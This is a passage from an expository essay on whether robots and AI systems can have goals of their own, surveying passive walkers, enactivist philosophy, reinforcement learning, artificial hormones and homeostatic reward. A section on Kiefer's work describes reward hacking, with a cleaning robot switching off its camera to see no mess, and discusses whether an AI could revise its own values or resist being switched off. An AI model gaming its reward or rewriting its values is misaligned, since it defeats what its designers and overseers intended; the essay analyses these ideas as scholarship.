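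A walker of this kind loses energy each time a foot hits the ground and gains energy as it descends. Suppose the slope supplies 2 joules a step and each impact removes a fifth of the walker's energy of motion (both numbers are invented). A walker that arrives at one impact with 15 joules will arrive at the next two with 14 and 13.2, while one that starts with 5 joules will have 6 and then 6.8. Both approach 10 joules, where the loss equals the gain. The walker corrects its speed in a way that closely resembles the negative feedback of Rosenblueth and colleagues, except that no part of it measures the error.

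A passive walker comes to a stop on level ground. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots, from Cornell, Delft and MIT, that use a little power instead of a slope. The Cornell robot's legs swing freely from the hip. Just before one foot lands, a spring extends the ankle of the other leg to push off, and a small motor then rewinds the spring. The robot's controller has 68 lines of code and receives about 20 bits of information per step, including about seven on ground contact.

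Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport:

c = energy used / (weight × distance travelled)

The Cornell robot weighs about 125 newtons, walks at 0.44 metres a second and uses 11 watts, so c = 11 / (125 × 0.44) = 0.2, about the same as for a person. The conventional humanoid of the time was Honda's ASIMO, whose computer controlled every joint throughout the stride. *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, an earlier draft by Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), put ASIMO's c at 3.2. They calculated this from its weight, battery capacity and stated walking time rather than measuring it, and the same figures actually give about 3.4. But 3.2 is about sixteen times the Cornell robot's value, so ASIMO's would still be much higher even if the estimate were well off.

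| Walker | Cost of transport | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | Walking at a comfortable pace |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | One spring-driven push per step, hip left free |
| ASIMO | 3.2 | Geared motors controlling every joint |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | Losses from storing power as highly compressed gas |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | A powerful computer on a light, slow robot |

Two of the three robots with passive-dynamic bodies therefore used more energy than ASIMO. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the gas supply and the computer rather than to the walking itself. The Delft robot's mechanical work supports their explanation, since it comes to only 0.08 on the same scale.

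The bodies also simplified control in the robots that were not efficient. The Delft robot has ankles like the mountings of skateboard wheels. When it starts to lean sideways, the ankle turns the foot so that the robot steers into the lean, much as a cyclist does, without a sensor detecting the lean. The MIT robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each departure from the intended gait. Before training, it could already walk down a ramp but not on flat ground, so it only had to learn to move its ankles to make up for the missing slope. When the experimenters erased what it had learned about moving but kept its estimate of how good each condition was, it relearned in about two minutes. MIT News wrote that the mechanical design solves a large part of the control problem.

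This supports the competence claim for external embodiment, but only for walking. The design also made the Cornell robot less versatile: it could only walk forward, whereas ASIMO could stop, turn and climb stairs. Even when best tuned, the Cornell robot succeeded on about 30% of attempts. Twelve years later, Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, still found powered robots of this type efficient but limited in stability, robustness and versatility.

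Once the Cornell robot was walking steadily, it usually failed by walking off the end of its narrow table or into a wall. An engineer could add a sensor to detect the edge, but according to a group of philosophers and biologists, the robot would still have no goals of its own, because a fall would be bad for the engineer's project and not for the robot.

### The argument from life

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had made this objection to the 1943 definition of purpose. He pointed out that a target-seeking torpedo exists whether it is running or switched off, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps functioning. An organism has needs because it can cease to exist, and Jonas thought that sensing and moving amount to purpose only when a need connects them.

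The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela gave the idea a biological form. In the early 1970s, he and Humberto Maturana had introduced the term *autopoiesis* for the way a living cell produces the components, including its own membrane, that make up the cell and go on producing it. Their successors call themselves enactivists, because they hold that a living thing brings forth, or enacts, a world that has significance for it. Di Paolo applied the argument to robots in 2003, and Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned it into a programme for AI. It has six steps:

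1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it ceases to exist. A stone lasts by doing nothing, but a bacterium that stops replacing its molecules falls apart.
2. What happens around it can therefore help or harm it. Sugar is only a chemical until there is a bacterium that can live on it, and then it is food.
3. So things are good or bad for the organism by a standard that comes from the organism's own way of existing. No observer has to supply the standard.
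4. An agent's goals are its own only if it has a standard of this kind.
5. A robot that senses and moves has a closed loop with its surroundings, but its existence does not depend on what it does in that loop. Its designer decides what counts as success.
6. The robot's goals are therefore imposed on it.

This gives the ownership claim the independent criterion it needs. It also explains why a low battery seems less serious than hunger. A robot with a dead battery can work again if someone recharges it, even days later, whereas a rat that has starved to death cannot be revived.

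Di Paolo later found a gap in the third step. Self-production is all or nothing, so it separates life from death but does not define what it means for things to get worse while a cell is still alive. He therefore added *adaptivity*, the capacity to register that one's condition is moving toward that boundary and to act before reaching it. Ashby's essential variables had limits of this kind, but Ashby had chosen them himself. Froese and Ziemke require an artificial agent to generate its own identity as a system and to regulate its dealings with the world in relation to the conditions under which it can continue to exist. They criticise the robotics that followed Brooks because a body with sensors does not meet either requirement by itself.

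The move from the second step to the third is probably the weakest part of the argument. It is a chemical fact that sugar keeps a bacterium going, but that fact may not justify the further claim that sugar is *good for* the bacterium from the bacterium's own point of view. *Living systems*, a critique of the enactivist position, argues similarly that the dynamics between organism and environment do not justify enactivists' talk of purposes. It contrasts enactivists with followers of the original theory of autopoiesis, who accept the same biology but describe it in strictly naturalistic terms. Maturana and Varela themselves at first called living systems purposeless machines, though Varela later changed his mind.

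### Robots that recovered from inverted vision

Di Paolo also built models that went some way toward the kind of agent his argument requires. In an experiment published in 2000, he simulated small round robots with two light sensors and two motors, linked by a network of artificial neurons. Each neuron had a normal range of activity. While its activity stayed within that range, its incoming connections kept their strengths. When its activity left the range, those connections changed until it returned. The principle comes from Ashby's homeostat, but the connections changed gradually instead of switching at random as Ashby's did.

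An evolutionary algorithm set the details by testing a population of robots, copying the most successful with small random changes, and repeating this over many generations. To succeed, a robot had to approach a series of lamps and keep its neurons within their ranges. Every robot the algorithm tested had its sensors the right way round.

Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. People who wear goggles that reverse left and right at first reach and turn the wrong way, and many adjust after days or weeks. The robots at first moved away from the lamps. This changed the pattern of light reaching their sensors and disrupted the activity of their neurons, which caused the connections to start changing. Eventually, robots that had never faced the problem before were approaching lamps again with their sensors still swapped.

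An ordinary evolved controller, with fixed connections, would have gone on fleeing the light, so the experiment is good evidence that internal regulation can make an agent more flexible. It is weaker evidence for ownership, because a neuron's normal range has nothing to do with lamps. The neurons settled when the robot approached a lamp because the algorithm had favoured robots in which the two went together. With a different history, a network might have brought its neurons back into range by parking the robot in a dark corner. Evolution has also tied thirst to drinking in animals, but water keeps an animal's cells working, whereas a simulated neuron suffers no damage when it is outside its range.

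In later simulations, Di Paolo and a colleague tried to produce a preference with the same mechanism. Their agent could approach either of two kinds of light, and evolution had linked each kind to a separate normal range for the neurons. The agent would keep to one light for a while and then switch to the other. While it was committed to one light, changes in its surroundings had little effect on its choice, but at other times they could alter it. The preference lay in the interaction between network, body and lights, with no stored value for "prefers the first light". The simulation thus models how a preference can last without an instruction to keep it. It still depended on a designer, because the experimenters again chose what evolution rewarded.

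Di Paolo seems to have seen the difficulty, and in 2003 he suggested that a robot need not be alive to have something to conserve. It could have a *habit*, a pattern of activity that sustains the internal conditions on which the pattern depends. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), he goes further and asks whether habits might themselves be autonomous identities, beyond the organism.

### Goals that survival does not explain

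Habits matter to the argument because many goals have little to do with staying alive. Salmon of several species die after swimming upstream to spawn. Harlow's monkeys took puzzles apart without a food reward. A hunger striker refuses food to change a law, and few human goals are more clearly a person's own. If an agent's interest in continuing to exist is what makes a goal its own, the hunger striker's goal should hardly belong to her.

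A defender of the argument can say that survival explains why anything matters to a creature, but not what each of its goals will be. On this view, metabolism creates a being with a point of view, and culture and experience then give it aims that may work against its metabolism. This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves culture and experience to explain most of what a creature's particular goals are. It also leaves open what makes a person's political aim her own rather than an idea she happens to repeat, which her metabolism does not explain.

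Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard of success and failure in activity itself. They start from *sensorimotor schemes*, learned patterns that connect perceiving with moving, such as looking for a toy and reaching for it. These schemes depend on one another, and a failure is a breakdown in their coordination. In their main example, a well-known infant mistake, a baby who has found a toy at place A several times will often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy at place B. On their account, the reach is an error by the baby's own standard because it conflicts with the rest of what the baby is doing.

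On this account the hunger striker does have a goal, because her refusal to eat fits with years of other commitments. But the account also makes it harder to defend the claim that goals require life. The definition of a scheme doesn't mention metabolism, and an engineer could presumably build a robot whose routines depend on one another and break down together. An enactivist can insist that such routines count only in a living body, but would then have to justify that requirement separately, and the appeal to habits was meant to help with the cases that the living body did not explain.

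### Goals from a learning history

We can use selection to explain what a thing is for without mentioning its needs. Hearts also make a noise, but their function is to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped blood in the past. Learning is also a form of selection, within one lifetime. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has applied this idea to artificial systems in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) and *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*.

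Butlin contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a trainer corrects each output separately. A program trained this way to label photographs gets better at labelling, but its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner's output affects what it meets next, and training strengthens an output because of the good results that follow. A robot that gives up a can now to recharge does so because recharging led to more cans in the past. Butlin concludes that such a system has goals and meets plausible conditions for minimal agency. If it also uses a model of its surroundings to compare what different actions would bring about, he thinks it can reasonably be said to act for reasons. This is close to the difference between the can-collecting robot that stores only which action worked and the one that stores what each action leads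 to.

This view has the advantage that researchers can check it. The training record shows which results strengthened which outputs, and devaluation shows whether the finished system still uses information about those results. The view also allows for goals that oppose survival, since training can reward a robot for driving into a fire.

Butlin's historical theory faces two difficulties. The first is that if someone copies a trained controller into a new robot, the copy behaves identically but has learned nothing itself. The theory can say that the copy inherits the original's goals, as a child's heart inherits its function, and this seems acceptable. The second is that designers choose the rewards, so an enactivist will say that Butlin has explained how a system can have goals but not how the goals can be its own. Nothing in the training history gives the system a reason to mind if it fails.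 The underlying disagreement is whether owning a goal requires minding failure, and neither side has proposed an experiment that would settle it.

### Whether a simulated stake is enough

If goals require self-production, software may be capable of it. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a simulation of a minimal cell. Particles moved about on a grid. A catalyst turned some of them into links, and the links joined into a closed chain around the catalyst. Links decayed at random, leaving gaps in the chain, but spare links trapped inside could drift into a gap and close it. When Barry McMullin tried to reproduce the program in the 1990s, the chains fell apart because the published description had left out a rule that stopped links inside the cell from bonding to one another too soon.

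The simulated cell persists only as long as it keeps repairing itself, so in one sense it has something at stake. One objection is that metabolism is an exchange of matter and energy, which a program describes but does not carry out. But Maturana and Varela had defined autopoiesis by how components are organised, not by what they are made of. If organisation is enough, the simulated cell arguably has the same standing as a living one. Otherwise, the theory needs an explanation of why the material matters.

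An engineer could make a robot face a real and irreversible loss by adding one component that permanently destroys its memory if the battery ever runs flat. Hardly anyone would say that this component had given the robot goals of its own. An enactivist would agree, because the robot still does not build itself. But this means that danger alone is not sufficient for having goals, so the enactivist has to defend the importance of self-production without relying on the intuition about having something to lose.

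### Entropy and the values of AI systems

A more recent version of the argument rests on physics rather than survival. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) asks what an AI system would need to share human values, as opposed to behaving as if it did. He argues that it must first be able to value something, and that programs on digital computers cannot.

Kiefer's central notion is entropy, a measure of how many possibilities remain open. Knowledge narrows the possibilities, and motivation, he argues, comes from a tendency to keep them wide within the limits that knowledge and bodily structure impose. One formal version, which other researchers developed under the name *empowerment*, measures how much control an agent has over a variety of outcomes:

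I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a robot chooses at random among four actions. At a crossroads, each action leads reliably to a different place, so H(S) is 2 bits, H(S|A) is 0 and empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end, every action leaves the robot where it is, so both terms are 0 and so is empowerment. On ice, the robot is equally likely to slide to any of the four places whatever it does, so both terms are 2 bits and empowerment is again 0. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore prefers crossroads to dead ends and ice, even if nobody has told it where to go.

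A digital computer can calculate this formula, so the formula cannot be what separates living agents from programs. Kiefer argues that the difference lies in the hardware. A digital chip suppresses the small random fluctuations in its parts so that each part counts as a clear 0 or 1. In living things, he argues, small-scale fluctuations build up into the activity of the whole, and variations in the physical medium are variations in what the agent believes and wants. Digital computers, in his phrase, "treat life as noise". He compares a program to a sign made of burning letters, where the message is in the shape of the letters and light bulbs could spell it just as well. Mortal computation is computation in which the knowledge cannot be separated from the particular hardware and dies with it.

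From this he derives a prediction about reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. According to Kiefer, a pure reinforcement learner could have no reason not to do this, because the reward is all it has to go on. He considers whether homeostatic objectives, like those of "feeling machines" with vulnerable bodies, might solve the problem. He grants that holding a quantity steady is a safer objective than increasing one without limit, but thinks the underlying fault would remain, because a simulated agent, whatever its objective, is controlled by a program that it could never have a reason of its own to change. People and animals do revise their own controls, for instance when they change a habit or learn to overcome a fear.

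Routtenberg and Lindy's rats are awkward for this account because they were alive, with the fluctuations Kiefer requires, and still chose brain stimulation over the food they needed. He regards such behaviour, like human addiction, as a pathology, and claims only that the entropic motive rules out short-sighted reward hacking as a rule. But a simpler explanation for reward hacking in artificial agents is that a reward imperfectly measures what the designer wanted, and agents learn to exploit the difference. That explanation applies to any learner, on any hardware. Supporting Kiefer's explanation would require training two agents on the same flawed reward, one on a digital chip and one on hardware that computes with its own noise, and finding that the digital agent exploited the flaw more. Kiefer reports no such comparison.

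Kiefer breaks with Jonas on self-preservation. If motivation is fundamentally a tendency toward open possibilities, then clinging to one's present form is a secondary habit that evolution added, and Kiefer likens an absolute insistence on it to cancer. On this view, an AI system with real motives need not fight to stay switched on. It could still be unsafe, because the ability to revise its own controls, which Kiefer prizes in a living agent, would also let it revise the values it shares with people. He hopes that reflection would bring it to something like the composure that Aristotle, Kant and Zen Buddhism recommend, in which no single urge dictates what one does, but people have the same architecture and do not reliably reach that state.

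Kiefer accepts that plankton meet his condition for agency and are therefore "deeply aligned with human beings". He does not think this refutes his account, but he grants that agreement on particular values also depends on a comparable scale of agency and on similarities in culture and learning history. Those further conditions matter most to anyone who wants an AI system to respect a particular human value, and digital systems already have at least one of them, a learning history. He would reply that without the right kind of motivation, the agreement is only an appearance, and that trusting it is the most serious immediate danger. This version of the safety claim could be right even if his physics is wrong, since a system can behave well in familiar situations and fail in new ones. But engineers can look for such failures directly, whatever the hardware.

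## 1997 to 2026: robots with drives and artificial hormones

Walter's tortoises only had to recharge. A robot that also has to keep warm usually can't do both at once, so it has to choose one activity, keep at it long enough to benefit, and switch before the other need becomes fatal. Roboticists call this the action-selection problem.

### Choosing between food and warmth

In the early 2000s, Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero of the University of Hertfordshire experimented with a Lego robot that had two drives, one for energy and one for temperature. Each drive was a deficit on a scale from 0 to 100, and the robot counted as dead if either deficit reached 100. It moved around an arena one metre square, where dark patches on the floor stood for food and bright ones for heat. Each time step on a food patch lowered the energy deficit by 1 and raised the temperature deficit by 0.3. A heat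 patch did the reverse, and each time step spent searching raised both deficits by 0.2.

The simplest rule is for the robot to reduce whichever deficit is larger. Suppose it reaches food with an energy deficit of 50.5 and a temperature deficit of 50. After one step of feeding, the deficits are 49.5 and 50.3, so the robot leaves for the heat source. If the journey takes 20 steps (an invented figure), it arrives with deficits of 53.5 and 54.3, warms itself for one step and sets off for the food again. Each round trip adds about 7 to both deficits. The robot spends nearly all its time travelling and dies after about seven trips.

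Avila-García and Cañamero avoided this by letting the robot's surroundings count as well as its deficits:

m = d + d × α × c

Here m is the strength of a motivation, d is the deficit behind it, c is the strength, from 0 to 1, of a matching cue such as a dark floor, and α is the cue's weight. If α and c are both 1, standing on food doubles the motivation to feed, and the robot in the example feeds for 23 steps instead of one.

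The same persistence can be dangerous. A robot on a heat patch with a temperature deficit of 50 and an energy deficit of 90 has a motivation of 100 to keep warming itself. It stays for five more steps and leaves with enough energy to search for 42 steps. That may be enough in an empty arena, but not if another robot is occupying the food. No single value of α suits both situations, so it would help to adjust α as conditions change.

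### From an event to a hormone to a choice

Cañamero had already described a way to make such adjustments in *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (1997). Her subject was a simulated creature in a two-dimensional world, the first stage of a project modelled on the development of an infant. The creature was a newborn, which acted mainly on bodily needs and basic emotions. Its program ran through a repeating cycle:

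1. It updated the creature's internal state variables, such as blood sugar and temperature.
2. It compared each variable with its set point. The error produced a drive, which a relevant object nearby could strengthen.
3. It checked for significant events, such as the arrival of an enemy. An event could trigger an emotion, which released hormones. These changed the internal variables, or the creature's readings of them, and so changed the drives.
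4. The strongest drive won, and the creature carried out the behaviour best able to reduce it.
5. The behaviour changed the creature's body and surroundings, and the cycle began again.

In an invented example, hunger is at 0.4, cold at 0.3 and the drive to avoid harm at 0.2. Hunger is the strongest drive, so the creature looks for food. An enemy then appears and triggers a hormone that adds 0.3 to the drive to avoid harm, bringing it to 0.5, and the creature flees. As the hormone fades, that drive drops below 0.4 and the creature goes back to looking for food.

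In this design, the hormone acts before the creature chooses what to do. It changes how strong each need appears, and the drives then compete as usual, so the designer doesn't have to write separate rules for fear interrupting feeding, resting and so on. The hormone can also make the creature act on a false reading of its own body, which helps the creature if the resulting action is useful and harms it otherwise.

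### The gland equations

In 1992, Ronald Arkin applied hormone-like signals to a robot's energy consumption. Neal and Timmis set out a more general method in *Timidity* (2003), treating emotional responses as part of how an artificial organism keeps itself stable. Their artificial endocrine system connects glands to a neural network, a controller that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With one gland and one hormone, the system needs three equations.

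The gland releases an amount r in proportion to its stimulation s:

r(t) = a × s(t)

The concentration C keeps a fraction b of its previous value and gains the new release:

C(t) = b × C(t − 1) + r(t)

The hormone then multiplies the inputs to an artificial neuron:

u = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ × C × Sᵢ × Mᵢ

In the last equation, xᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its ordinary weight, Sᵢ is that connection's sensitivity to the hormone, and Mᵢ measures how well the hormone matches the connection's receptor. The sum u determines what the neuron does. The same hormone concentration can therefore have a strong effect on some connections, a weak effect on others and no special role in the rest of the controller.

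In this example with invented numbers, a robot becomes timid after collisions. Here a = 0.5, b = 0.8, and S and M are both 1. A collision gives a stimulation of 1. A distant object always produces a reading of 0.5 on a connection of weight 1, and the robot turns away if u exceeds 0.3.

| Step | Collision | Hormone C | Signal u from the distant object | Robot turns away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 | No |
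| 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 3 | No | 0.72 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 4 | No | 0.58 | 0.29 | No |

The object and the weight are the same at every step. At step 3 nothing is touching the robot, yet it avoids an object that it ignored at step 1, because some hormone remains from the earlier collisions. The value of b sets how long the hormone lasts. With b = 0.8, half of it disappears in about three steps, and with b = 0.99, in about 69.

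The second equation is a running average that gives recent events more weight. Its biological name adds nothing to the calculation, but the average is useful. Sauze and Neal point out in *Endocrine Inspired Modulation of Artificial Neural Networks for Mobile Robotics* that neural controllers react well to immediate stimuli, such as a deviation from course, but respond poorly to conditions that change gradually. This is true of networks whose output depends only on their current inputs. A recurrent network, which feeds some of its activity back into itself, has its own memory and could learn to keep such an average without an artificial gland.

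*A Neural-Endocrine Architecture for Foraging in Swarm Robotic Systems* describes a gland that can release hormone in response to the robot's internal states as well as outside stimuli. Sauze tied a hormone to the battery of a sailing robot that had very limited electrical power. The hormone modulated a neural network that controlled the steering and the sail, so a single internal variable could influence both. Finnis (2020) traces this work from Neal and Timmis's original system through power management to six-legged robots and groups of robots.

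### Two robots competing for the same patches

Designers build artificial hormones to change a robot's behaviour, so it is not surprising when they do. Castro, Malfaz and Salichs (2014) set out a stricter standard, which they find in the work of Cañamero and of Matthias Scheutz. They say a designer has to show that emotions improve a robot's performance, because emotions don't in themselves make it more intelligent.

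In 2004, Avila-García and Cañamero put two Lego robots in one arena, where each tried to feed and warm itself. A controller that had worked for a single robot went wrong in two ways. A robot could stay at one resource until it died from lack of the other, and one robot could bump the other off a patch, interrupting its feeding.

The artificial hormone's concentration, C, was the robot's risk of death plus a signal that its rival was in view. The risk of death rose as the robot's deficits approached the fatal limit. The hormone lowered α, the weight given to cues, according to α = 1 − C, with a minimum of 0. It also switched off the robot's response to its bumpers when the rival was in front and the risk of death was low, so the robot kept pushing instead of backing away.

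The first effect keeps the robot from lingering on the heat patch. Suppose its energy deficit of 90 produces a hormone level of 0.6. Then α falls from 1 to 0.4, and the motivation to keep warming falls from 100 to 70. The motivation to feed, at 90, is now stronger, so the robot leaves at once instead of five steps later.

The experimenters ran 16 trials of 1,200 steps, about five minutes each, and measured whether the robots alternated between feeding and warming in a stable pattern that kept their deficits within limits. With the hormone, the robots recovered this pattern. They also did things nobody had programmed as separate behaviours. A robot on a patch would leave it when its rival approached and drive straight at the rival. It pushed if its own deficits were low, but if they were high, its bumpers still worked and it turned away on contact. An observer might have called the pushing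 aggression, the turning away fear, and the whole sequence a defence of territory.

However, the comparison was an uneven test of hormones, because the robot with the hormone had a signal for its rival and a measure of its own danger, and the original controller used neither. A fairer comparison would have used a controller with the same two signals and two ordinary rules, one to ignore tempting cues when close to death and one to keep pushing when the rival is ahead and there is no danger. The hormone was a compact way of writing these rules. It did not persist over time, because its level depended only on the robot's present condition and what it could see at that moment. The experiment is good evidence that a robot with several needs benefits from adjusting how it chooses between them, but it doesn't show that the adjustment has to resemble a hormone.

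The hormone's persistence did matter in a follow-up design. Avila-García and Cañamero gave the robot a third variable, bodily integrity, which fell when a predator robot rammed it and which it could restore in a nest. The robot's forward-facing sensor rarely detected the predator, and usually only briefly. At each sighting, an artificial gland like Neal and Timmis's released a hormone that faded slowly and made the robot register more damage than it had. This strengthened its motivation to go to the nest while the predator was out of sight but likely to be nearby. Because the robot responded before the expected damage occurred, this was a simple form of allostasis, which Ashby's homeostat lacked. A timer that started at each sighting could have had much the same effect.

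### Hedonic value

A need can also affect what an agent learns, by changing how much reward an outcome brings. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, simulated an agent that could eat, rest and interact with objects to satisfy its drives of hunger, fatigue and curiosity. It learned with two kinds of neural network, an actor that scored the possible behaviours and a critic that predicted future reward. Any sudden change in an internal variable set off a brief hormone pulse, which triggered learning. The pulse faded much faster than the needs changed, so it did not act as a lasting mood.

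The reward for an action was the reduction in the agent's overall deficit divided by the deficit that remained. Cutting the deficit from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore gave a reward of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, while cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 gave a reward of 1. This is odd, because Cos and colleagues' motivating example is that food gives more pleasure on an empty stomach, yet their formula gives a larger reward for the last mouthful than for the first. The formula may still help the agent finish satisfying its needs, but it does not model how hunger makes food more attractive.

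The reward also rose when useful objects were rare. Under the printed formula, the reward for the same relief was about 1.7 times as large in the hardest environment as in the easiest, although the changes described in the accompanying text are much larger. The experimenters set this factor separately for each environment, so the agent did not have to discover how scarce the objects were.

They ran 20 simulations in each of three environments. In the ideal one, every object allowed all three behaviours (eating, resting and interacting), and the agent met an object roughly every other step. In the abundant one, it met an object every three or four steps, and each allowed interacting and either eating or resting. In the scarce one, it met an object about every ten steps, and each allowed only one behaviour. After training, the agent needed an average of 11 actions to get from a random state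 of need to a comfortable one in the ideal environment, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one.

In the ideal environment, the agent's choices matched its most urgent need about 20% of the time at first and 72% by the end. In the abundant environment, the final figure was about 65%. In the scarce environment, the agent mostly learned to use whatever the nearest object offered. This makes sense, since an agent that waits for food may waste the next ten steps and find only somewhere to rest. A fifth of the agent's choices during learning were random, so they could not have matched its needs perfectly.

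Cos and colleagues conclude that this way of computing reward leads to faster adaptation than a fixed reward, but they didn't test an agent with a fixed reward. To describe what their agent had learned, they compared its choices with two theoretical rules, "serve the most urgent need" and "use the nearest object". The three environments also differed in difficulty, so the figures of 11, 18 and 26 can't isolate the effect of the reward. A fair control would keep the same networks, with the same drives as inputs, and give a fixed reward for reaching the comfortable state. Such an agent might also learn to be choosy when objects are plentiful and opportunistic when they are scarce. Cos and colleagues accept that a fixed reward can produce adaptive behaviour, so it remains to be tested whether their reward makes learning faster.

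### A motivational signal from battery and clock

Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, ran the same controllers with and without an internal signal. Four simulated agents search a walled area of 24 by 36 metres for a radio beacon, and finish when the estimated error in its position is half a metre or less. The agents learn which actions bring reward (instrumental learning) and attach value to cues (Pavlovian learning). These cues draw them toward doorways, where the beacon's signal may improve, and away from areas without satellite positioning.

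The motivational signal M combines the state of the battery with the time already used, both as fractions of their maximum:

M = 0.4 × (1 − battery) + 0.4 × elapsed time

It starts at 0, stands at 0.4 when half of the battery and half of the time are gone, and reaches 0.8 when both run out. It acts in two places. The program subtracts 0.6 × M from every reward, so a step costs nothing extra at the start and 0.48 at the very end. It also divides a quantity called the temperature, which controls how random the agent's choices are, by 1 + M. In the usual version of this choice rule, an agent at a temperature of 1.2 picks the better of two actions, whose values differ by 1, about 70% of the time. With M at 0.8, the figure is about 82%. (The formula as printed divides in a place where the temperature would cancel out, so the usual version is presumably what Shan and colleagues used.)

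In a comparison using the same random seed, agents with the motivational signal were heading for the beacon by the 100th training episode, while those without it were still wandering. By episode 1,200, both groups took direct routes without collisions. Over 40 simulations, the signal reduced the number of steps to the goal during training for all four types of controller, with or without cues and with or without planning. The controller that combined the signal with both cues and planning settled fastest, after around 200 episodes. Shan and colleagues report the signal's effect as learning curves, without giving a percentage.

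Faster learning is an advantage, particularly on hardware, where each failed attempt takes time and may break something. It is weaker evidence for an internal drive, because standard methods have effects similar to the signal's main ones. Learners are often given a small fixed penalty for each step to teach them short routes, but the agents without the signal received no such penalty. Gradually reducing randomness is also standard, and all the agents already did this from episode to episode. The comparison lacked a control agent with a fixed step penalty and a faster reduction in randomness. If that agent learned as quickly, the advantage would not be specific to the battery and the clock.

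The signal M is also unusual for a drive because no action can reduce it during a mission. The battery only drains and elapsed time only increases, so the agent can at most slow the rise of M by hovering, which uses less power than moving. Shan and colleagues nevertheless compare M to hunger and describe a feedback loop in which efficient behaviour lowers it. The agent also cannot learn to take a different route when its battery is low, because its table of action values has entries for positions but not for battery levels.

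Shan and colleagues also liken their agents to rats that learned the layout of a maze by exploring it when they weren't hungry, then ran straight to the food once they were. Testing for the same effect in software would require letting an agent explore without the signal, then switching the signal on and checking whether the agent improved at once. The study instead compared agents that had the signal throughout with agents that never had it.

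### One number for many settings

The best case for artificial hormones is that they simplify the design of a controller. Suppose a controller has 50 connections and should behave more cautiously when power is short. A designer could store a second set of 50 weights and write rules for moving between the two sets. With a hormone, she sets the sensitivity of each connection once and then changes only the hormone level. The connections that should change together do so, and intermediate levels of caution need no extra work. This suits Sauze's sailing robot because its steering and sail control share a small power supply.

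Relying on one hormone also limits the controller, because it can move the 50 settings along only one path, from relaxed to cautious. If the robot needs different settings for low power in calm weather than for low power in a storm, the designer has to add a second hormone and decide how the two interact. A network that receives the battery level as an ordinary input can in principle learn any of these combinations, although it may need more training and the result may be harder to understand.

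Artificial hormones are therefore a convenient way to build something that other designs can also provide, which falls well short of what the behaviour claim requires. They offer some support for the competence claim where computing power is scarce or every trial is expensive, but comparisons so far have not separated the benefit of a drive from that of extra information or an ordinary penalty for each step.

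Drives also don't guarantee goal-directed behaviour. If a dark patch in Avila-García and Cañamero's arena stopped supplying food, a robot standing on it would be no better off than Walter's tortoise at a lamp with no charger, and as it grew hungrier, its motivation to stay would only strengthen. A planner that stores what each action leads to could account for the change. Shan and colleagues found that their signal made the most difference in the controllers without a planner, where it may have done part of what planning would have done, with less computation.

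## 2006 to 2026: reward defined as the relief of an internal need

Reinforcement learning explains how an agent can come to collect more reward, but not why anything should be rewarding. In the designs described so far, people chose the numbers. Sutton and Barto set the penalty for a dead battery at 3, and Shan and colleagues decided how much a low battery should reduce every reward. This may suit an engineer, who chooses the reward to make the robot do what she wants. It is less helpful for explaining animals, because a rat has no designer. Reward is usually defined as whatever animals seek, so it is circular to explain their behavior by saying that they seek reward.

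### Rewards selected for their results

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto treated reward as a product of selection. Their proposal separates two scores. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, for example by how much it ate. A reward function R supplies the numbers the agent learns from along the way. The best reward function R* is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

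R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life of an agent that learns from R, and E is the average over many such lives. Evolution does this kind of search in animals, and a designer can do it on a computer.

The reward function that leads an agent to the highest fitness often differs from the fitness measure itself. In one simulation, fitness was the amount of food an agent ate from two boxes, which stayed empty for the first half of its life. During that time, a reward only for eating gave the agent nothing to learn from. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so agents that learned from it already knew how to open them when the food arrived. In another simulation, fitness was the amount of time an agent spent not being hungry, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward function also depended on thirst, although the fitness measure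 did not include it.

The thirst result gives a designer who cares only about a task a reason to build in an internal need, but the strength of that reason depends on the agent's limits. A perfect planner that already knew how its world worked would do at least as well with fitness as its reward, because it would be maximising the right thing directly. The competence claim is therefore a practical question of whether a reward that includes a need produces better results than one that doesn't, for a given learner with a given amount of time and computing power. The proposal offers no general formula for the reward, and finding the best one can require simulating many lives for every candidate reward.

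### The drive formula

Barto and George Konidaris had already tried a more direct approach in 2006. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2006 reward as a weighted sum of drives, each ranging from 0 for total dissatisfaction to 1 for total satiation. The weights changed over time to give more importance to resources that were hard to reach.

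Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, two theorists of the brain, gave the idea its present form in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They took from Hull the idea that reward is the reduction of a drive, and defined the drive as a kind of distance from the set points:

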